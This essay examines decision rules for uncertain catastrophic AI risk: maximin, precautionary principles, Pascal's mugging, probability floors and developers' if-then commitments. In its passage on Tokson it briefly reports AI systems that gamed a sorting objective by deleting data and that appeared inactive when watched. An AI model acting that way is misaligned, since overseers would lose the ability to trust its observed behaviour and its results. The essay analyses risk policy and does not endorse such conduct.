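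Gardiner illustrated Rawls's conditions with a choice between two options. The first will either pay $100 or get you shot, and the second will either pay $50 or earn you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, taking the second seems only sensible, because the extra $50 is trivial compared with being shot. Turning to public policy, Gardiner argued that climate change and genetically modified crops meet the same conditions. Sunstein remarks that the crops now look like a badly dated example, which is a reason for caution in applying the argument to any new technology.

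In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) objected that maximin leads to absurd choices in ordinary life. In his example, a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the flight might crash, maximin requires taking the dull job, however safe flying is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi added that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

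A defender of Rawls can reply that this example doesn't meet his conditions, because airlines have extensive accident records and the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job. But Harsanyi's underlying objection is that it's irrational to let an unlikely misfortune wholly determine behaviour, however small its probability. This applies to the developer's table too. If a safe system with safeguards were worth a billion instead of 80, and a catastrophic one meant a loss of only 1 instead of 1,000, maximin would still require the developer to halt. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but only when maximising expected utility would lead to much the same result.

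Sunstein's own view is close to Harsanyi's in most cases. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but finds it attractive under four conditions. Under the first two, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already justify eliminating the worst case, because it is either fairly likely or bad enough to outweigh its low probability. Under the third, the probabilities have "fat tails", meaning that very bad outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones. The fourth is uncertainty in Knight's sense, where maximin has most to add because people cannot do the usual cost-benefit calculation.

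Critics often say that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this criticism for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, because the critics' examples rely on small, known probabilities. He takes more seriously the objection that the rule is trivial when it is safe to use. If people lose almost nothing by avoiding a possible catastrophe, everyone will agree to avoid it, whatever their theory of decisions. The difficult cases are those in which they would lose a lot. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by guarding against it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly even when they can't estimate probabilities.

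The conditions under which maximin is most plausible give the developer a stronger case for strong safeguards than for halting, unless the safeguards work badly or the benefits of AI turn out to be small. Adding safeguards gives up 20 out of 100 and improves the worst payoff by 9,000. Halting gives up another 80 and improves it by another 1,000. In Rawls's terms, a developer might care little about losing the 20, but few people would care so little about losing everything AI might offer. Sunstein notes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

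### Errors in the argument behind an estimate

People sometimes dismiss a danger because an expert has calculated that its probability is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

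P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens. This is a thousand times the report's figure, so nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Even if a more refined calculation lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, the total chance of disaster would still be about one in a million.

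The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Experts also make errors when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual explosion was 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving one of the materials, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

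Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for instance by creating a form of matter that converts everything it touches. One analysis put this danger at less than two in a billion per year for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the published risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected bound was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw did not overturn the reassuring conclusion.

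*The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that another team put the probability of catastrophe below one in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After a critic named Kent pointed out problems, the team changed the bound to one in 50,000 and stopped trying to say how much risk was acceptable.

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer who argues that a system has only a one in a million chance of causing catastrophe. Under the original table, the developer should proceed without safeguards. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability of catastrophe is then about 0.5%, which is high enough to justify safeguards but far too low to justify halting. To rely on the one in a million figure, the developer needs separate evidence that a mistake in the argument would be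 harmless. Independent arguments for the same conclusion help, because the danger remains only if all of them fail.

This correction matters much less for larger estimates. A small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%, but it should lower extremely high ones. Roman Yampolskiy, for example, puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.99%. With the same 5% chance of a flaw and 10% chance of catastrophe if there is one, that figure falls to about 95.5%.

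Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two dangers cancel out. A more serious difficulty, which they acknowledge in the collider case, is that people have very little idea how likely disaster is if the argument fails, so although the method exposes false precision, the number it produces is partly a guess.

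### Do unreliable estimates favour doing nothing?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not base policy on guesses about the probability of human extinction by AI. They argue that forecasters can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works in this case. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but extinction by AI has no precedent. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts by combining physics with observations of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is personal judgement, but well-informed people disagree widely about the probability.

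Participants in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert still put the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median for forecasting specialists was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

A good track record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. One always reports it, and the other rounds anything below 1% up to 1%, which exaggerates some risks enormously. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under one standard scoring method, and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly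 because people who worry about the danger are more likely to join the communities that forecast it.

This is a strong argument against treating any particular figure as a measurement, but it gives weaker support to Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to restricting AI development. In the developer's table, proceeding without safeguards is best only if the probability is below 0.22%, and someone who thinks all the estimates are worthless has no grounds for believing that the probability is so low. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk is itself a judgement about probabilities.

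Their stronger, political reason is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who proposes restrictions must justify the estimate behind them. This is a serious objection to burdensome measures such as banning the open release of AI models. But it concerns who has to make the case, not how dangerous AI is, and Huw Price placed the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk, because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe would do more harm. A developer who releases a dangerous system also imposes a risk on other people without their consent.

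Unreliable estimates don't automatically justify planning for the worst case either. A developer who distrusts every number has no better evidence for 10% than for 0.1%, and the reckless-rival example shows that halting can also have a terrible worst case. Sunstein observes that new technologies may offer "miracles", very large gains whose probability is just as hard to estimate. Someone who plans for every possible disaster but ignores these gains is treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently.

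Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The second requirement is much stricter than the first. If there is no danger, the safeguards in the table cost 20 and achieve nothing, so they fail it. Almost any insurance policy would fail too, since it loses money if nothing goes wrong. Measures pass only if they have other benefits, as better protection against hackers might. A government that adopted only such measures would be treating the risk as zero when deciding whether to pay for protection.

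It is more reasonable to ask only that an option do well across the range of plausible probabilities. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* defines choosing one option over another as "objectively rational" if the chosen option's expected value is at least as high under every probability in the set. If the plausible range is 0.3% to 5%, safeguards have a higher expected value than either proceeding or halting throughout, so the developer can choose them without settling on a number or planning for the worst. The two medians from the 2022 tournament, 0.38% and 3%, differ by a factor of eight, but safeguards are the best option under both. If the range includes 12%, the upper quartile of the experts' estimates, no option is best throughout, and the developer needs a further rule.

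One such rule, robust satisficing, is to choose the option that remains good enough under the widest range of conditions. *Robust Policy Strategies* (2021) distinguishes this from guarding against the worst case. If the developer needs an expected value of at least 50, proceeding is good enough only up to a probability of catastrophe of about 0.5%, safeguards are good enough up to about 2.8%, and halting never is. But if the developer only wants to avoid an expected loss, halting is good enough at every probability. The choice therefore depends on what counts as good enough, which people can discuss openly but may not agree on.

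These results also depend on how well the safeguards work. In the original table, they remove 90% of the loss. If they removed only half, they would be the best option only at probabilities between about 0.4% and 1.6%. Experts in the Delphi study expected risk-reduction efforts to reduce the largest AI risks by roughly half. If the safeguards removed just a fifth of the loss, they would not be the best option at any probability. The developer should then proceed if the probability is below about 1% and halt if it is higher, so it would need to know whether the true probability was above or below 1%.

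## Can the exact probability be ignored once it passes some minimum?

In *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* (2010), the philosopher Henry Shue, writing about climate change, argues that people should act promptly to prevent a possible loss if it is massive, its likelihood is above a minimum and preventing it doesn't cost too much. In such cases, they should "ignore entirely questions of probability beyond a certain minimal level of likelihood". Unlike Cheney, Shue uses evidence to decide which dangers qualify.

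### Shue's three conditions

Shue requires the possible loss to be massive, such as the collapse of the farming that feeds the world, or flooding of low-lying coasts that would drive huge numbers of people from their homes. It also matters to Shue that other people would bear the risk. Someone may choose to climb a dangerous mountain but may not force a stranger up it, and future generations can neither consent to a ruined climate nor defend themselves against it.

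The loss must also be significantly likely, though nobody has to put a number on it. Instead, scientists must understand the mechanism that would cause the loss and see that the conditions for it are building up. Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement" in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015). We needn't prepare for all the oxygen on Earth bursting into flame, disastrous as that would be, because we know of no mechanism that could cause it. Climate change meets the requirement because scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and can measure the gases accumulating.

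Finally, the cost of prevention must not be excessive. Shue compares it with the size of the possible loss. A cost that is too high for preventing one extra hurricane a year may be reasonable for saving scores of major cities from the sea. Shue also considers what else the money could do. Fighting climate change would cost too much if it meant abandoning the 18 million people who, by Shue's figure, die of starvation each year.

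Shue concludes that when all three conditions hold, the only acceptable probability of the loss is as close to zero as people can get it without inordinate cost. An unknown probability may well be high. Shue points out that a probability can be unknown for reasons other than being small, though people tend to assume it is small. People should therefore keep reducing the danger until further reductions cost too much, or until they find compelling evidence that the probability is low.

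Waiting for that evidence can itself be a mistake. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not think the West Antarctic Ice Sheet was likely to collapse this century. Research published in 2014 found that the collapse was already irreversible, although most of it would probably take another 200 to 300 years. By then, the last chance to prevent it had passed, before most people knew about it. Shue adds that we can sometimes prevent a disaster without knowing every combination of conditions that could cause it, by removing one condition that all the combinations need. Carbon emissions seem to be such a condition for several climate disasters.

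### When the exact probability makes no difference

This argument is appealing largely because a measure is worth buying at any probability above its break-even point. The $100 million safeguard from the earlier example, which removes a tenth of a $100 trillion loss, is worth buying whether the probability is 0.2% or 20%. But the $1 trillion delay, which removes just as much, breaks even at 10%, so it is worth its cost at 20% but not at 0.2%.

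Shue compares the cost with the size of the possible loss, not with the expected loss. By that comparison, a cost of $1 trillion might not be excessive, because it is only 1% of a $100 trillion loss. The argument therefore adds to ordinary cost-benefit weighing only when precautions are expensive, as the delay is, and there it is much less convincing. If the probability is 0.2%, the delay's expected benefit is $20 billion, a fiftieth of its cost. Shue could reply that 0.2% is low enough to drop the precaution, but then someone has to set the minimum probability, which makes the exact probability important again. Shue acknowledges that more needs to be said about when costs are excessive.

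### Does catastrophic AI failure meet the conditions?

A catastrophe that kills more than ten million people is clearly a massive loss. The condition on likelihood is harder to judge for AI. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the legal scholar Matthew Tokson breaks most scenarios of extinction by AI into three steps: developers build AI that is more capable than people, they fail to align it with human goals, and the AI displaces or destroys humanity.

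Tokson offers precedents for each step. AI already beats people at chess, Go and some aspects of aerial combat, and its abilities have been growing fast. Existing systems have also pursued the wrong goals. One that was trained to sort data quickly learned to delete all of it, because that was the quickest way, and another learned to appear inactive when researchers were watching. For the last step, Tokson points to the species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out. Since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems, other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

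This is weaker than the evidence about the climate, where Shue can cite observations, theory, computer models and geological history that all support the same mechanism. In AI, the growth in capabilities is easy to see, but the argument that a misaligned system could lead to catastrophe relies largely on an analogy with animals, which, unlike the people building AI, did not design the species that displaced them. AI meets the part of Shue's test about accumulating conditions better than the part about a well-understood mechanism.

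Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion, although it is possible. Under Shue's test, AI is different because companies are openly trying to build AI that is more capable than people, whereas nobody has seen the conditions for an alien invasion building up.

Tokson suggests estimating the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the three steps. Probabilities of 80%, 30% and 20% give a total of about 5%, while halving each gives 0.6%. Small disagreements about the steps become large ones about the total, which is a good reason to want a rule that doesn't require the total. Tokson also says that most AI experts in a recent survey put the probability of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or higher. The median in the 2023 survey of 1,321 researchers was 5%, but Shue's argument doesn't depend on which figure is right.

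The comparison with climate change supports drastic action on AI least when it comes to what people would have to give up. Shue thinks that many emissions serve frivolous purposes and that other sources of energy can replace fossil fuels. Eliminating the worst cases of AI, by contrast, would mean giving up the extraordinary gains that Sunstein expects from it. Not building highly capable AI would be the surest way to prevent Tokson's scenarios, since it is the one condition they all need, but it would also mean losing most of those gains.

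Tokson favours more modest measures, such as the basic safety requirements in SB 1047, a bill proposed in California in 2024. Tokson also accepts that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it blocked probably outweighed the harms it prevented. Shue's conditions support such measures more clearly than they support a halt.

### Other versions of the precautionary principle

Shue's argument is one version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm even before anyone has proved that it will happen. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the principle is partly a reaction to cases such as asbestos, where proof of the link with lung disease often came too late to prevent severe damage. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack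 of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. A stronger version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in the United States, calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" and requires the people who want to carry it out to prove that it is safe.

Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone can comply with the Rio version without taking any precautions, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their excuse. The Wingspread version calls for action, but it leaves open who should pay, how much precaution is enough and what counts as a threat.

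Stephen Gardiner's version, from *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), is closer to Shue's. He recommends planning for the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold and all the outcomes considered are realistic. One of Rawls's conditions is that people care little about further gains. This is stricter than Shue's condition that the sacrifice not be excessive, because people may care a great deal about what they give up and still not find the sacrifice excessive. The case for forgoing AI that might cure diseases would probably fail Gardiner's test even if it passed Shue's.

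The philosopher Greg Bognar objects that Gardiner's principle is redundant because, in the cases it covers, people would make the same choices by treating all the outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected utility. Defenders reply that the equal probabilities would be made up. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects instead that no single rule can capture precaution, citing several different precautionary practices in navigation.

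Simon Caney comes closest to a pure as-if-certain rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that human rights are too fundamental to discount. If one course of action could plausibly violate them and another could not, people must treat the violation as certain, however unlikely it is. He adds that in climate change the benefits of taking the risk go almost entirely to the affluent, while the harm falls mainly on the poor. The rule is persuasive when a safe alternative exists, but it gives no guidance when every option could plausibly violate someone's rights.

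*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends precautions against worst cases on three grounds. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off precautions with immediate costs and distant benefits, and probabilities are sometimes unknown. The first two justify correcting mistakes in the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, and only the third justifies departing from it. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes a milder rule for irreversible harms that regulators don't yet understand, under which they would pay to keep open the option of preventing the harm later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price.

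Sunstein also describes a society that faces up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser dangers that are very likely. If it spends heavily to eliminate even one catastrophe, it may have nothing left to address a serious harm with a 90% chance of happening. Shue's condition about other uses of the money is meant to prevent this, but applying it requires comparing the dangers, which is hard without some idea of their probabilities.

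### When the precaution could cause a catastrophe

The philosopher Neil Manson noticed that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: a harm, a level of evidence and a remedy. He mainly criticized a version he called the catastrophe principle, under which a catastrophic harm need only be possible to justify the remedy. Turner and Hartzell compare his objection to a well-known reply to Pascal's wager.

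The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in the Christian God, since the mere possibility of eternal punishment outweighs anything they could gain by not believing. Critics reply that there might be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Likewise, a precaution might lead to catastrophe. No one can prove, for example, that giving up fossil fuels wouldn't wreck the world economy and set off a nuclear war. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to trigger the catastrophe principle, the principle both requires giving up fossil fuels and forbids it.

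Shue can answer that economic collapse followed by nuclear war fails the anti-paranoia requirement, because nobody sees the conditions for it accumulating. A floor, whether a number or a standard of evidence, removes far-fetched catastrophes from both sides. But Turner and Hartzell point out that the standard of evidence is hard to set. If it is too low, every risky activity counts as a threat, and if it is too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain dangers it was meant for.

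A floor also doesn't help when the precaution itself carries a realistic risk of catastrophe. Suppose that continuing to develop AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and stopping has a 2% chance because a more reckless developer might take over. Both risks are above a 1% floor, and competition between developers is a well-understood mechanism. Someone who ignores differences between probabilities above the floor has no reason to prefer the 2% risk to the 10% risk. Choosing the smaller danger requires at least a rough comparison of the probabilities. The exact probability can therefore be ignored only when the catastrophes on one side are much more likely or much worse than those on the other.

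### Pascal's mugging

If there were no floor at all, people could end up making sacrifices for absurd possibilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), imagines Pascal meeting a mugger who has no weapon. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. In the dialogue, which *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes, Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep the promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, so the expected gain is

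1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 happy days,

at a price of one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Philosophers use the term fanaticism for letting a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweigh everything else. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* constructs a similar mugging from research on existential risk, in which the prize is humanity's long-term future. People who treat any possible loss as certain are even easier to mug than Pascal. The mugger had to promise Pascal quadrillions of days of life, but could get their wallets by threatening anything slightly worse than losing them.

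The probabilities in debates about AI are far higher than this. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests one in 10 billion as a reasonably Pascalian probability, and argues that people who think a risk is one in 1,000 are wrong to dismiss it as Pascalian. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds that people can learn to reason sensibly about chances of one in 100 or even one in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion. A floor just high enough to exclude the mugger's claim would therefore not exclude a 0.5% risk of AI catastrophe, and anyone who wants to ignore that risk needs a different argument.

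### Can people simply ignore tiny probabilities?

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Monton argues that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Nicolaus Bernoulli made the same proposal in 1714 as a solution to the St. Petersburg paradox.

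In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The probability halves each time while the prize doubles, so every possible ending adds $1 to the expected value. There is no limit on the number of tosses, so the expected value is infinite, yet few people would pay a large sum to play. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in 1,000 counts only the first nine endings and values the game at $9, which is a much more sensible price.

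But a floor leads to strange choices when probabilities are close to it. With a 1% floor, a 1% chance of saving one person is better than a 0.99% chance of saving everyone on Earth. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this kind of theory timid, because at the floor no prize is large enough to make up for even a slightly lower probability. The alternative, which they call reckless, would have someone give up 100 more years of life for a one in a trillion chance of an extremely long life, and so almost certainly die at once.

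Avoiding both is hard. Suppose someone is sure to live 100 more years and can trade this for a 0.1% lower chance of a vastly longer life. The trade looks good, and so does the next one on similar terms. After about 27,600 such trades, the chance of surviving is one in a trillion. Anyone who wants to stop before then has to refuse a trade that looks as good as the previous one, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism, partly because rejecting it leads to problems of this kind.

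The minimum is also hard to define precisely. Cibinel (2023) argues that any exact procedure for ignoring small probabilities either still leads to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences, and that letting the minimum vary with context doesn't solve the problem. Circular preferences can arise, for example, when a developer with two safeguards ignores any difference in risk smaller than one percentage point.

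| Option | Annual cost | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards | $2 million | 0% |
| One safeguard | $1 million | 0.9% |
| No safeguards | $0 | 1.8% |

The developer prefers one safeguard to two, because it saves $1 million and the extra 0.9 points of risk don't count. For the same reason, the developer prefers none to one. But the difference between none and two is 1.8 points, which does count, so the developer also prefers two to none, and its preferences form a cycle.

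Another approach is to limit how valuable any outcome can be. If no reward could be worth more than a million happy days to Pascal, the mugger's offer would have an expected value of one ten-billionth of a day. Pascal could then refuse it without ignoring any probability. But once an outcome is close to the limit, making it much better or worse hardly changes its value, so a disaster that kills eight billion people might count as little worse than one that kills four billion.

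### Splitting one risk into several

Applying a minimum probability to each scenario separately can lead an analyst to ignore a large risk. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through one of four routes: an engineered disease, an attack on power grids, a war started by automated weapons, or a loss of control over AI itself. Each has a 0.5% chance, and no two can happen together. An analyst who uses a 1% minimum ignores all four and concludes that there is nothing to worry about. A colleague who agrees about every fact but treats the four routes as a single scenario, "catastrophe caused by AI", finds a 2% risk and acts on it.

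The natural fix is to add up the probabilities of all the routes to the same outcome before applying the floor. This works for the four routes, but people still have to decide what counts as the same outcome. A 2% risk over a century is about 0.02% a year, which is below the floor if each year is counted separately. If five developers each create an independent 0.5% risk, each risk is below the floor, although the total is about 2.5%. People can also group risks too broadly, for example by counting AI with asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war as causes of human extinction, in which case AI may pass the floor only because of the other dangers.

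The repaired floor also has to apply to the total risk, not to how much each precaution reduces it. Suppose 100 research groups could each lower a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points. Each group's contribution would be below a 1% floor, but if every group skipped the work for that reason, they would leave in place a risk they could have eliminated together.

Expected-value reasoning doesn't need these repairs. Four routes with a 0.5% chance each have the same total expected loss as one danger with a 2% chance, provided the harm is the same. Splitting a danger into routes is also less of a problem for Shue's test than for a numerical floor, because a route with a known mechanism and accumulating conditions still qualifies when it is described separately. But extremely unlikely dangers can also pass Shue's test. The philosopher David Resnik, who defends another version of the precautionary principle,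 accepts that a threat can be scientifically plausible and still be almost impossible.

### Taking a small risk many times

Suppose a developer releases 200 AI models, and each release has an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer can avoid disaster only if all 200 go well, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A developer who applies a 1% floor to each release separately ignores the risk every time, even though the combined risk passes 1% with the third release.

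The developer can fix this by applying the minimum to the whole policy. If it releases all 200 models without extra safeguards, the probability of a catastrophe is 63%, so it adopts the safeguards for every release. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends seatbelts in a similar way. The risk on any one journey is tiny, but wearing a seatbelt reduces the risk over a lifetime of driving.

Applying the threshold to the combined risk of all planned releases works if the developer chooses the policy once and keeps to it. If the developer reconsiders before each release and counts only the remaining risk, it will drop the safeguards near the end. Suppose the threshold is 1% and each release carries a 0.5% risk. With three releases left, the remaining risk is about 1.5%, so the developer keeps the safeguards. With two left, the risk is just under 1%, so the developer drops them, although the last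 two releases are as dangerous as the first two. Counting the earlier releases would avoid this, but a risk that has already passed without harm is an odd reason to take more care now.

It is also unclear which releases a policy should cover. The developer could count its own releases this year, everything it will ever release, or the releases of the whole industry. A broader policy leaves fewer risks below the floor. An annual risk of one in a million is far below 1%, but over 100,000 years it adds up to about 10%.

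A very low floor is much less sensitive to these choices. Pascal would have to accept the mugger's offer about 100 trillion times to have a 1% chance of being repaid, so no realistic policy brings the mugger above a 1% floor. A 0.5% risk passes that floor after only three repetitions. It is therefore much easier to defend using a floor to exclude fantasies than to exclude chances of one in 100 or one in 200, where people still have to weigh the total risk against a precaution's drawbacks and benefits.

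## How do AI developers' if-then commitments turn uncertainty into action?

Developers can test what an AI model is able to do but not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, so if-then commitments depend on capabilities. The developer promises to hold a model back if the safeguards aren't ready. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses one detailed example to explain how such promises work. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. He is married to the president of Anthropic, which published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies.

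Karnofsky recommends if-then commitments as a compromise between people who think dangerous capabilities are imminent and people who think they may never arrive. The two groups don't have to agree on a probability, because the first expects the commitments to trigger safeguards soon and the second expects them to require little more than testing.

### The parts of a commitment

In Karnofsky's main example, the threat is a model that can replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of them want to, but a widely available model with that knowledge could advise anyone who asked. The threat is still a hypothesis, and Karnofsky accepts that strict controls on materials, such as DNA made to order, might stop even a well-advised terrorist.

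The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10%. The imagined attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no specialist knowledge. The commitment therefore includes the probability that an attempted attack succeeds with the model's help, but not the probability that anyone attempts one.

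Testers can't directly measure whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack, because they would have to ask volunteers to build and release a weapon. They can instead give volunteers laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless microbe, or ask the model questions about biology, which is much faster and cheaper. Most tests in 2024 used questions, which are much easier than guiding a real attacker. A model that fails these tests almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability, but passing them doesn't show that a model has it. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly, or overrate it because it has memorised the answers.

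Since the tests are imperfect and models keep improving, a developer can leave a margin and act when a model comes near the threshold. Anthropic's original policy set this margin at a sixfold increase in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing wasn't mature enough to predict how large the margin should be.

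In Karnofsky's example, a developer whose model reaches the threshold must reliably prevent users from getting the dangerous advice out of it. The developer must also make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model and remove its restrictions. The developer can test the protection against misuse by hiring a team to try to break it, but even if the team fails, there may still be a way through.

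A developer that can't provide the safeguards should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky expects this to mean, in practice, pausing development when warning signs appear. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy included a commitment to pause, which the company removed in 2026.

### Probability in the choice of threshold

People who write an if-then commitment have to decide which capabilities it should cover. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes criteria close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In principle, the safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. Karnofsky looked for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a "substantial likelihood" of doing more than $10 billion.

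Besides advising amateurs on weapons, the six capabilities on the list include helping a state with moderate resources build much more destructive ones, finding new software vulnerabilities far faster, and automating AI research. Karnofsky called the list a sketch and said that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of how likely the corresponding disasters were. Companies had explained even less about how they chose their own thresholds.

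One of the criteria excludes cheap precautions. If a quick and inexpensive measure can eliminate a risk, Karnofsky sees no need for a commitment, because the developer can adopt the measure as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible. This agrees with the break-even formula, under which a cheap safeguard against an enormous loss is worth adopting at almost any probability. But the criterion reserves commitments for precautions that are expensive or need long preparation, where the probability matters most. The people who choose the threshold still have to make a rough estimate of that probability before the model exists, so that nobody has to make one later under commercial pressure.

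### When nobody can rule the capability out

A promise to act "if a model has capability X" doesn't specify what to do when nobody knows whether the model has it. Karnofsky thought it would probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely. A developer therefore needs to choose a standard of proof. The developer could add safeguards only after someone shows that the capability is present, or add them whenever nobody can show that it is absent.

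Anthropic moved to the stricter standard in October 2024. Instead of relying on tests specified in advance, its staff had to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows how this worked for ASL-3, a set of safeguards named after the company's AI Safety Levels. Anthropic could release a model with ordinary ASL-2 safeguards if its capabilities were far enough from the threshold. Otherwise it had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and check that the model didn't need even stronger ones. A model of uncertain ability couldn't qualify for release under ASL-2, so it received the same safeguards as a model known to be dangerous.

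How easily doubt triggers this rule depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the dangerous capability. A model with the capability passes a biology test 99% of the time. A model without it passes 20% of the time if the test is demanding, but 95% of the time if the test is too easy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the following chances that the model has the capability.

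| Test | If the model fails | If the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0.14% | 35% |
| Too easy | 2.2% | 10.4% |

Failing the demanding test is very reassuring, but passing the easy one barely raises the probability that the model has the capability, from 10% to 10.4%. A developer that waits for proof would add no safeguards in any of the four cases. One that must rule the capability out would add them in both cases where the model passes, and perhaps at 2.2% as well, since "sufficiently far" isn't defined numerically. The rule still needs a probability threshold, but leaves it to the judgement of whoever decides how much doubt is tolerable.

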